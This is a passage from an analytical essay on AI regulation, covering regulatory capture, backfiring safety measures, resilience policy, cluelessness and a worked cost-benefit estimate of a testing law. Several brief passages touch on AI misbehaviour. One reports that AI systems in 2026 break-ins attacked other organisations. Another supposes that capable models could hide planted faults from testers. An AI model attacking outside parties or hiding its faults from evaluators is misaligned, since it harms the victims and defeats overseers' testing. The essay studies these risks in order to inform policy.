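The warning sign would be a growing gap between the best internal models and the best public ones, but outsiders can't see that gap unless companies report it. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use. In the comments on Maxwell Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a stronger requirement that companies tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could build AGI in secret. Amodei's proposal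 addresses the problem more directly, since its rules would apply to training and internal use.

### Incumbents shape the rules

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued that regulation often serves the companies it covers, and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* notes that his analysis makes capture predictable. AI developers have both the money to lobby and technical knowledge that legislators lack. One of the 272 experts consulted for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) thought companies that undermine regulation by lobbying should bear far more responsibility than they otherwise would.

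If AI companies gain too much influence over the rules meant to regulate them, those rules can burden newcomers or spare the leading companies. Kokotajlo fears the latter. He thought rules built around tests and safeguards could become a "selective pause" that exempted the large companies that most needed to pause, and his disillusionment about this was part of why he left OpenAI. He sees some appeal in a simple pause because it is harder to corrupt than a complicated set of rules. But simple rules can also fail. For example, a limit on computation can become less effective as better methods let companies build more capable systems without exceeding it.

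One test for regulatory capture is whether a law makes the leading companies change anything. SB 53 does poorly on this test, since it mostly requires what they were already doing. But it also exempts smaller developers from most of its duties, which a large company trying to burden its rivals would not want.

### Weak rules that reassure

A weak law can also make people think that lawmakers have dealt with the problem. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) describes how companies respond to a rule by reducing their formal exposure to it, pushing risks onto customers, or replacing a regulated practice with a less visible one. Regulators then see good compliance while the harm returns in another form.

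A 2023 post, *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, argues that campaigning for AI laws without mentioning extinction could fail to prevent it. If legislators banned models that help make biological weapons or that users can trick into ignoring their safeguards, companies might spend billions fixing those faults and then keep building more capable systems until one killed everyone. Campaigners who then asked for stricter rules would have to explain why companies that had solved the stated problem still couldn't proceed, and the officials who administered the old law might resist changing its purpose. The post therefore urges campaigners to tell politicians openly that they fear extinction. It also warns that governments told about a dangerous technology may rush to acquire it.

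One commenter thought that even flawed rules would help if AI advanced slowly enough for society to respond to accidents. The post's author answered that people should try to save everyone in the world they actually live in, rather than hope for an easier one. The commenter replied that nobody knows which world that is. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI will advance slowly, and that gradual regulation has a 50% chance of working if it does and no chance otherwise. Gradual regulation then has a 40% chance of working overall, which the commenter argued is much better than an approach with a 5% chance of working however fast AI advances.

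The author later partly changed their mind. After talking to people in policy, they thought it might be fine to raise other risks first to get a meeting, and then discuss extinction too. They also reported that some of the mistakes they had feared had happened. In a second note on the post, they said it no longer fully represents their views but still communicates something useful.

Freitas-Groff studied other policies and found only slight signs that passing one leads to further steps or to a backlash. If a weak AI law were reducing demand for a stronger one, legislators would start to cite it as a reason to vote against new bills. The opposite happened in California after the attack on Hugging Face, when critics called SB 53 too narrow and OpenAI itself asked the state to extend it.

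### Power gathers in the state

Tabarrok argues that governments would make the most dangerous uses of AI more likely. Politicians have strong incentives to focus on the next election, their own country and small, well-organised groups. Most of the cost of a global catastrophe would fall on foreigners and later generations, so he expects governments to neglect it, as he thinks they have neglected debt and climate change. Governments also want AI for their armies and police. His main precedent is nuclear technology, where governments cracked down on civilian use but raced each other to build weapons.

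Tabarrok also thinks that successful campaigns can produce laws that work against their goals. The American environmental movement won the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to review the environmental effects of their decisions. He says the act now has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar or wind farms, and so obstructs the move to clean energy. AI campaigners may have even less control over how politicians use their warnings. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs.

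Kokotajlo replied that supporters of regulation already know it often goes wrong, but believe that "worlds that don't regulate AGI are even more doomed". He compared regulating AGI to operating on a patient who will probably die without surgery. He wants only rules that would work if officials carried them out well, not more AI regulation in general. At a minimum, he wants companies to report their systems' capabilities and publish their reasons for believing that the systems have the intended goals and limits. His most ambitious proposal is to confine AGI research to a single United Nations project, where a diverse group of countries could watch the work and vote on each major training run.

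Another commenter, Richard Ngo, objected that rules strict enough for people who consider catastrophe almost certain could themselves cause one, either through totalitarianism or because governments are worse than companies at making AI safe. Whether such rules reduce the total risk depends partly on how large the original danger is. In an invented example, a measure halves the risk from AI but adds a 10-point risk of permanent tyranny. The total risk would then fall to about 50% for someone who put the original risk at 80%, but rise to about 15% for someone who put it at 10%.

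Kokotajlo thinks some kinds of regulation would reduce the risk of totalitarianism, which advanced AI could increase even without regulation. This is plausible for public reporting, but much less so for powers that officials can use in secret. Exemptions for the military, orders that no court can review and emergency powers that never expire would be signs that a law is concentrating power.

Tabarrok's argument also depends on companies being better guardians than governments. He says companies give more weight to the future because it affects the value of their assets, just as a retiring farmer has reason to keep the soil fertile before selling the farm. But unlike the farmer, who owns the soil, an AI company owns almost none of what a global catastrophe would destroy.

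### Safety that leads to a worse failure

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* (2024) that safety measures could be dangerous even if they work. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is 4 feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. With chalk she would climb higher before falling, and might die instead of breaking a few bones, so it would be wrong to give it to her. Their argument about AI has the same structure:

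1. A safety failure will certainly happen, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures increase the power we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

Together, these premises imply that we should not make AI safer. A testing law might prevent a disaster that would have killed 10,000 people, and so allow companies to build a system whose first failure kills billions.

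An optimist would reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices. Perfect safety also becomes harder to achieve as the stakes rise because it requires ever greater precision, which destruction does not. Even if AI improves our defences as fast as it increases the danger, a brief lapse could be disastrous. They make similar objections to measures that limit the damage after a failure.

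Their standard for safety is extremely demanding. Compared with a certain disaster that kills 10,000 people, a possible disaster that kills 8 billion would cause fewer deaths on average only if its chance were below 1 in 800,000. But this comparison assumes that the smaller disaster would prevent the larger one. A climber who falls has to start again from the ground, while AI developers would still have their chips, models and knowledge after an accident. Unless the accident persuaded governments to stop them, people would suffer the small disaster and still face the risk of the large one.

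Cappelen and colleagues consider a related case, in which a terrorist plans to attack a village, then a town, then a city. They agree that we should save the village if the other attacks will happen anyway. But they argue that with AI, nobody can be sure the later catastrophe will happen, and safety measures might bring it closer by attracting investment. Laws that make AI look safer without making it much safer carry this risk. One sign would be companies giving stronger systems riskier jobs because earlier ones had passed the legally required tests. The argument doesn't count against a cap on computing power or a power to block training, because those measures stop AI systems from becoming more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that it might even support bans on some research or restrictions on hardware.

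### Resilience as an alternative to restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that restricting access to AI makes society more fragile. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they criticise what they call nonproliferation, which includes licences for powerful models, export controls and bans on publishing a model's weights. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that the cost keeps falling. Restrictions would also leave a few companies supplying everyone. A flaw in one model could then expose every service that uses it, as flaws in Microsoft Windows exposed computers to worms in the 2000s. If someone stole the model, a society that had relied on keeping it secret would have few other defences. Only those companies' researchers would have the deep access that safety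 research needs.

They would concentrate on resilience, which means preparing in advance to limit the damage from any source. Three of their four categories of policy are "no regret" measures, which they expect to help whatever happens with AI:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press;
- building up the knowledge and expertise that governments need, including through research and transparency rules for developers;
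- direct precautions such as early warning systems, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers.

The fourth category includes promoting competition and openly available models. The paper admits that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control, so it advises governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in May 2026, they were more willing to accept some restrictions. They wrote that evaluations before release could give defenders time to prepare, and that controls on chip exports are a modest intervention. But they estimated that models anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions gain only months. To gain more time, a government would have to license releases and restrict open models, and they asked supporters of restrictions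 how far they would go. The next month, the Trump administration's export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, which suggests that they were right to worry that restrictions could gradually lead to licensing.

Kapoor and Narayanan also explain that governments neglect resilience because it requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, whereas the executive can restrict a few companies by itself. This also weakens their own proposal, because hospitals and power companies won't necessarily improve their defences if a legislature decides not to restrict AI.

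Resilience works best against misuse. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon still needs materials and equipment, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders. Resilience offers much less protection against an AI system that takes permanent control, because recovery might be impossible. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that danger speculative, partly because they expect developers to catch and redesign a reckless system before trusting it with important decisions. The break-ins of 2026 weaken this argument. Developers did discover the reckless behaviour before giving their systems control of anything vital, but some discovered it only after the systems had attacked other organisations.

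### Simple and complex cluelessness

Several of these effects could happen at once, alongside the benefits the law's supporters hope for. Philosophers call people clueless when they can't predict ethically important consequences of their actions. Greaves distinguishes two forms of this problem.

In cases of simple cluelessness, you have no reason to expect the unknown effects to favour one choice over another. If you help an elderly woman across a road, you delay the traffic by a few seconds, which may change who meets whom and which children are born. One of them might become a dictator. But not helping her could just as easily produce a dictator, so these possibilities cancel out when you decide what to do.

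Complex cluelessness arises when there are real reasons to expect the unforeseeable effects of one choice to be better than those of another, reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets. Saving children from malaria changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes.

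Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, explains the difference by distinguishing sensitive from insensitive causal links. A link is sensitive if small changes in circumstances would break it. The link between flipping a switch and a lamp turning on is fairly insensitive, because it holds whatever the weather. The link between helping the woman and the birth of a particular child is extremely sensitive, because it depends on countless other details of that day's traffic. Friederich thinks we can usually ignore effects of this kind. Complex cluelessness typically involves several insensitive links that push in different directions.

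The same distinction applies to an AI law. By changing people's jobs and meetings, the law will affect who is born and who eventually runs a government, but nobody has reason to expect those effects to be good rather than bad, so a legislator can ignore them. Other effects would occur under many governments and versions of the law, because tests find some faults, companies try to avoid costs, and armies want powerful weapons. A legislator can't dismiss these effects as chance, and their combined effect is hard to judge.

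The benefits of some laws depend more on circumstances than others. A security rule that keeps thieves out should be useful in most circumstances. A reporting rule can lead to a stronger law only if there is an accident of the right size, someone reports it, and the legislature is willing to act. We still shouldn't ignore that benefit the way we ignore the unborn dictator, because reporting an accident is more likely to lead to a useful law than hiding one is.

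### Whether attempts to shape the long term backfire

Friederich concludes that attempts to improve the long-term future are "prone to backfiring". One of his examples is research into cooling the Earth by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. The research helps only if scientists show that the method could work, policymakers learn about it and plan its use, and somebody carries out the plan. But once policymakers see the method as an option, they may do less to cut emissions, so the research could make the planet warmer. The particles would also change rainfall. Even a small trial might weaken the will to cut emissions, so it would be hard to find out in advance whether the research does more good than harm.

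He gives similar examples for other dangers. Cutting nuclear arsenals could make a first strike more attractive by weakening the other side's ability to retaliate. A developer that cares about safety and tries to stay ahead of its rivals could build dangerous AI before anyone knows how to control it. Publicising a risk can give ideas to people who want to cause harm.

Friederich accepts that people today may have an unusual chance to help later generations, if the risk of extinction is exceptionally high or AI is about to lock in civilisation's values. He also accepts that some "no regrets" measures may avoid the problem, though he finds it surprisingly hard to think of promising ones. He is more optimistic about near-term efforts to do good, because researchers can study their side effects. The charity evaluator GiveWell, for example, checked whether giving out bednets made mosquitoes more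 resistant to insecticide, damaged local markets for nets, caused unequal treatment or took skilled workers from more urgent jobs. It concluded that none of these was likely to outweigh the benefits. A legislature could similarly check whether a law on children's chatbots was pushing teenagers towards unregulated ones.

Longtermists can accept that an action might backfire and still expect it to do more good than harm. Greaves and MacAskill call it overly pessimistic to insist that AI safety work is at least as likely to backfire as to succeed. This is a fair reply to the strongest reading of Friederich's claim, because his examples show how good intentions can lead to harm but not how often they do. Rejecting a law also has long-term effects that nobody can predict, so cluelessness doesn't favour leaving AI unregulated. But Greaves and MacAskill are defending carefully chosen spending, which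 is easier to adjust than a statute full of compromises.

They also suggest that a society unsure how to help the distant future could pay for research into the question, or save money until a good opportunity appears. Research into the side effects of AI laws would help legislators. Saving is less attractive if dangerous systems could arrive within a few years, and society would then also have to weigh the harm from waiting.

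### Laws that do the least harm if they are wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor advise policymakers to prefer measures that would still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them prove false. The danger an AI law targets might be much smaller than its supporters believe, in which case the law's burdens matter most. The law could also increase a danger that is real. The table covers both possibilities for several kinds of law. Its entries are judgements based on the mechanisms above, not measured effects.

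| Type of law | If the danger is small | How it could raise the risk | What would limit the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Costs little and still exposes fraud and other dangers | Reassures legislators who might have done more | Regular review |
| Incident reporting | Costs little and helps prevent ordinary accidents | Reveals useful methods to attackers or rivals | Confidential details and a public summary |
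| Laws against present harms | Still prevent those harms | Take legislators' attention from stricter laws | Separate bills for separate dangers |
| Tests required only before release | Delay some useful products | Encourage companies to keep strong models private | Tests before internal use as well |
| Power to block training | Could deprive people of large benefits | Moves work abroad or concentrates power in the state | Court review, an expiry date and agreements with other countries |

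Whistleblower protection comes closest to passing both tests. It gives a company little reason to move, covers models that the public never sees, and gives officials no new control over research. Incident reporting is nearly as safe, but the risk depends on what companies disclose. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* warns that intelligence agencies will pay much more attention to what AI can do than to why it is dangerous. A public report that a model can break into a rival country's networks could therefore encourage the race that the law was supposed to slow. Officials need the technical details, but the public mainly needs to know that the incident happened and whether the company has fixed the cause.

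Laws against present harms are also relatively safe choices, because their main benefits don't depend on any forecast about catastrophe.

The safest laws may also do too little. Neither whistleblower protection nor incident reporting lets anyone stop a dangerous training run. Someone who thinks that catastrophe is likely and close may reasonably accept the larger risks of a power to block such runs, as Kokotajlo's comparison with surgery suggests. They still have to show that this power is more likely to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one.

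## Estimating a law's effect on catastrophic risk

Supporters of a power to block training have to show that it would prevent more harm than it causes, which eventually requires quantifying both. Nobody knows the right numbers, but a calculation with illustrative figures can show how large an effect would justify a law, and which disagreements about AI change the conclusion.

### A worked estimate for one law

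Suppose Congress passes a frontier-model law that makes developers test their most capable models for dangerous abilities before using or releasing them, and lets officials block the models that fail. To estimate how much the law lowers the risk of a global catastrophe over the next ten years, multiply four numbers:

- *p*, the chance that AI causes a global catastrophe in that time if the law does not pass;
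- *s*, the share of those catastrophes that lie on a path the law touches, for example because an American company builds the dangerous model;
- *b*, the chance that the law is in force when the danger arrives, and would not have been without this vote;
- *c*, the chance that compliance with the law then prevents the catastrophe.

Each number applies only if the earlier conditions hold. The table uses a favourable and a sceptical set of inputs, and all eight inputs are illustrative. Evidence on developers' conduct, how long laws last and how they fail makes some values more plausible than others, but nobody can derive any of these figures from it.

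| | Favourable | Sceptical | Favourable ÷ sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*, chance of catastrophe | 5% | 0.5% | 10 |
| *s*, share on a path the law touches | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| *b*, chance the law still binds | 70% | 30% | 2.3 |
| *c*, chance compliance changes the outcome | 2% | 0.1% | 20 |
| Cut in risk, in percentage points | 0.021 | 0.000015 | 1,400 |
| American lives saved in expectation | 38,500 | 28 | 1,400 |
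| Value of those lives | $270 billion | $190 million | 1,400 |
| Value discounted over ten years | $137 billion | $98 million | 1,400 |

The last three rows follow Shulman and Thornley, who assume that a global catastrophe would kill five-ninths of 330 million Americans, value each life at $7 million and discount by 7% a year. The favourable inputs are generous, because they imply that one law would achieve about a fifth of the 0.1-point minimum reduction that Shulman and Thornley expect from their whole package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI.

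Like their calculation, both totals exclude foreigners' lives and permanent subjugation without mass killing. They also exclude smaller disasters that the same tests might prevent. However, counting only Americans who are already alive would lower both totals by about a fifth.

### The smallest effect that justifies the law

Using the discounted figures, a law that costs $1 billion is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 650,000. The favourable estimate of the law's effect is 137 times that threshold, while the sceptical estimate is about a tenth of it. If the law also prevents present harm, a smaller cut in catastrophic risk is enough to justify it. For example, if it prevented $900 million of fraud and injury, it would almost break even on the sceptical estimate.

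The law's cost has to include the benefits it delays. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* includes a ten-year jump in life expectancy among its forecasts for rapid AI progress. Suppose the law delayed a treatment by one year and 1,000 Americans died as a result. At $7 million per death, the law's cost would rise from $1 billion to $8 billion, and it would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 82,000 to justify that cost.

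### Allowing for a law that raises the risk

So far the calculation assumes that the law can only help. Suppose there is a chance *q* that it raises the risk by as much as it would otherwise lower it. If the size of the change is *d*, the expected cut is

(1 − *q*)*d* − *qd* = (1 − 2*q*)*d*.

A 10% chance that the law backfires removes a fifth of the expected benefit, and a 25% chance removes half. At 40%, the favourable estimate falls from $137 billion to about $27 billion, and at 50% the expected benefit is zero. A supporter who accepts the favourable inputs can therefore be very unsure whether the law helps and still have a case for spending $1 billion on it. Under the sceptical inputs, the expected benefit does not exceed the cost even if the law has no chance of backfiring.

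The expected benefit falls faster as *q* rises if the possible harm is larger than the possible benefit. If backfiring would raise the risk by three times as much as success would lower it, the factor becomes 1 − 4*q*, and the expected benefit disappears once *q* reaches 25%. A law that started an arms race might fit this description. Someone facing complex cluelessness can't settle on a value for *q*, but the formula still shows how much the estimate depends on it. In the favourable case, each ten-point increase in *q* lowers the estimated benefit by about $27 billion.

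### Why the average of the two estimates misleads

A compromise between the supporter's and the sceptic's estimates depends on how they are averaged. Giving each set of inputs a 50% chance produces an average benefit of about $69 billion, nearly all of it from the favourable case. The geometric mean, which is 37 times larger than the sceptical estimate and 37 times smaller than the favourable one, is only about $3.7 billion. The first figure would easily justify a law that costs $10 billion, but the second would not.

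In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates warns that estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe also have this problem. When someone multiplies several inputs that could each be wrong by a factor of ten or more, a few combinations of high values pull the average well above most of the possible results. Bates's own best estimate of the risk from out-of-control AI was about 1.6%.

Cost-benefit analysis uses the average, so the lower midpoint isn't necessarily the better guide. But the average depends heavily on the weight given to the optimistic case. If the sceptical inputs are otherwise right, a 0.7% chance that the optimistic ones are right is enough to justify a $1 billion law, and hardly anyone can tell a 0.7% chance of this kind from a 0.07% chance. The same caution applies to harm, because a law powerful enough to have the optimistic effect could also do great damage if it backfired.

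### Whether anyone can estimate the chance of catastrophe

Many people doubt that *p* means anything. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) mocks the habit of making up a number when a question has too many parts to keep in mind. His example is Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher who put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give the most detailed argument for this view in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction by AI.

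One way to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but there haven't been any. Past animal extinctions are little help in predicting whether people will build a superhuman AI system or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that deaths from AI so far don't help either, because there have been too few to establish a trend, and any trend would reflect today's technology rather than the technology people fear.

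Another way to estimate a probability is to calculate it from a reliable theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to work out how often large ones occur. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and government.

That leaves personal judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars, had a median of 0.38%. These differences remained after the participants had spent months trying to persuade each other.

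Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't settle who is right, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes exaggerated estimates of rare events. They imagine two forecasters. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so she overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the first forecaster is better would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

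They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on such numbers. A democratic government owes people an explanation when it limits their freedom, and a forecaster's hunch doesn't provide one.

One of the essay's readers replied that uncertainty also weakens the case against regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is hard to know if nobody can estimate that risk. They favour policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader added that such policies should also help if the risk is high. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that forecasting methods are immature, but predicts that experts will keep disagreeing until human-level AI either arrives or clearly fails to. Governments that wait for agreement may therefore wait until it is too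 late to act.

A legislature that weighs the law's costs and benefits also has to assume some reduction in risk, even if it doesn't state a number. Anyone who votes against the $1 billion law on cost-benefit grounds is acting as if it cuts the risk by less than 1 in 650,000. The required value of *p* is sometimes so low that the dispute between forecasters doesn't matter. The law is worth its cost if *p* is above about 0.04%, or 1 in 2,700, with the favourable values of *s*, *b* and *c*, or above about 5% with the sceptical values.

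Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much stronger against expensive laws. If the law cost $100 billion, a supporter using the favourable values would need *p* to be above about 3.6%, and the case for the law would depend on the kind of estimate Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

### What the forecasting panels found

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In May and June 2026, it asked about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) compares a slow future, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, with a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then.

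In September, the Forecasting Research Institute asked four leading AI models similar questions (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). Such models now predict ordinary events about as well as superforecasters do.

| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, with no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
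| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, with no assumption about progress | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

Linear interpolation between the experts' forecasts for 2030 and 2050 gives a probability of catastrophe of about 0.8% over the next ten years, or 2.2% if progress is rapid. The sceptical *p* of 0.5% is close to the median expert's view, and the favourable 5% is well above it. Replacing 5% with 0.8% lowers the favourable estimate from $137 billion to about $22 billion. Even that is probably too high, because the estimate assumes 5 billion deaths, which is less likely than the death of a tenth of humanity that the experts were forecasting.

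The definition of a catastrophe can affect a risk estimate more than the experts' opinions do. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. This sounds far more alarming than the figures in the table, but a million deaths or $100 billion in losses counted as a catastrophe, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). A million deaths is one five-thousandth of a global catastrophe, so using 10% as *p* in the calculation would be a serious mistake.

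Another problem is that the panel's forecasts of catastrophe already assume some regulation, whereas *p* is the risk without the law in question. Some of the panel's forecasters expected a warning event to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, and the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

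Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay illustrated the difference with asteroids. If humanity would certainly deflect a dangerous asteroid, the chance of extinction is almost zero, but that is no reason to give up on deflection. The reader doubted that AI has a clear baseline, since companies make their systems more controllable as part of selling them. This is a serious problem for a single estimate of "the risk from AI", but a less serious one for an estimate of one bill's effect, because the baseline can include everything companies and governments would do without the bill.

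### Why the experts disagree

*Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyses arguments by prominent supporters and critics of AI on a popular podcast, found that they disagreed mainly about causes and predictions, rather than about values such as how much future generations matter. Earlier work that brought opposing experts together for months reached a similar conclusion, and their views converged little. A longtermist can therefore agree about a law with someone who cares only about the living, if both expect it to have the same effects, and disagree with another longtermist who expects different ones.

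*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) discusses a study in which a concerned group put the risk of existential catastrophe at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. The concerned group gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones, while the sceptics thought sweeping changes usually happen slowly. They also differed in how much they trusted theoretical arguments with many steps.

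Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks a single probability hides how much of an estimate comes from ignorance. He proposes that experts divide their confidence between evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against one, and what they don't know. One expert might assign 25% to the first, 75% to the second and nothing to ignorance. Another might assign 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6%. Both would report a probability of 25%, because a quarter of the evidence each one has points to a catastrophe, but only the first expert has much evidence.

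This would help a legislature decide whether to act or to pay for research. Legislators would still have to use judgement because, as Lohn admits, experts would be trying to quantify the unknowable.

Forecasts of AI progress that can be checked have mostly been too low. In late 2025, the panel's median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a model had already reached 33% by the time the institute published the results. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

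This weakens the usual advice to trust superforecasters over AI experts. The low estimates of catastrophe could still be right, because an AI system can be very capable and still do what people want. But the experts themselves forecast that a catastrophe by 2050 is five times as likely if progress is rapid as if it is slow. So someone who expected slow progress and now sees rapid progress should raise their estimate of the risk. Experts and superforecasters are already moving in that direction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), they expected AI to have a larger impact on society by 2040 than they had nine months earlier.

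### The input that matters most

The chance that compliance changes the outcome, *c*, matters more for judging this law than *p*, although public debate concentrates on *p*. The sceptical estimate of the law's benefit is $98 million. Replacing only *b* with its favourable value raises the benefit to about $230 million, replacing only *s* raises it to about $290 million, and replacing only *p* raises it to about $980 million. Replacing only *c* raises it to nearly $2 billion, and is the only single change that brings the benefit above a cost of $1 billion.

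The range for *c* is wide because six steps lie between the power to block models and a safer world, and modest disagreements about each step multiply. If each step has slightly better than an even chance of succeeding, all six succeed about 2% of the time. If each has slightly less than a one-in-three chance, all six succeed about 0.1% of the time, which is a twentyfold difference in the law's estimated effect.

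Forecasters could estimate *c* by predicting the risk of a catastrophe with and without the law. The white paper for the institute's AI forecasts includes preliminary predictions of this kind. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they are hard to interpret because legislators are more likely to pass a strict law after a frightening incident. The risk may therefore be higher in the futures that contain the law, even if the law reduces it. A useful forecast has to hold everything else constant.

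Alexander reports that AI models did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year ago. Its researchers are now studying the problem with a strategy game, in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes, though no one can test an act of Congress this way.

The evidence is firmer for smaller disasters. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert thought the yearly risk would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched expert teams at solving laboratory problems with viruses. A law that removed this whole increase would save at least 1,200 lives a year in expectation. The institute also asked how well safeguards would work, and researchers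 could test many of them directly.

Insurance could provide similar evidence. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the federal government make insurers price the most severe AI risks, as it has long done for hypothetical terrorist attacks. If insurers then charged less to developers that met a law's requirements, the discount would be a rough estimate of how much compliance reduces risk. However, insurers have little reason to price extinction accurately, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

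Forecasters could also use the method in *Conditional Trees* to identify which results over the next two years would most change estimates of *c*. For that paper, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters to find questions whose answers would most change the interviewees' minds about extinction by 2100.

For a law that relies on testing, one such result would be how often testers detect a danger when one exists. Officials could give them models with planted faults and count how many they catch. A high score would not prove that *c* is high, because a more capable model might hide its faults better and officials might still fail to act. A low score would be more decisive, because if testers caught only one planted fault in a thousand, *c* could hardly be much above the sceptical estimate of 0.1%, unless the prospect of testing made developers more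 careful.
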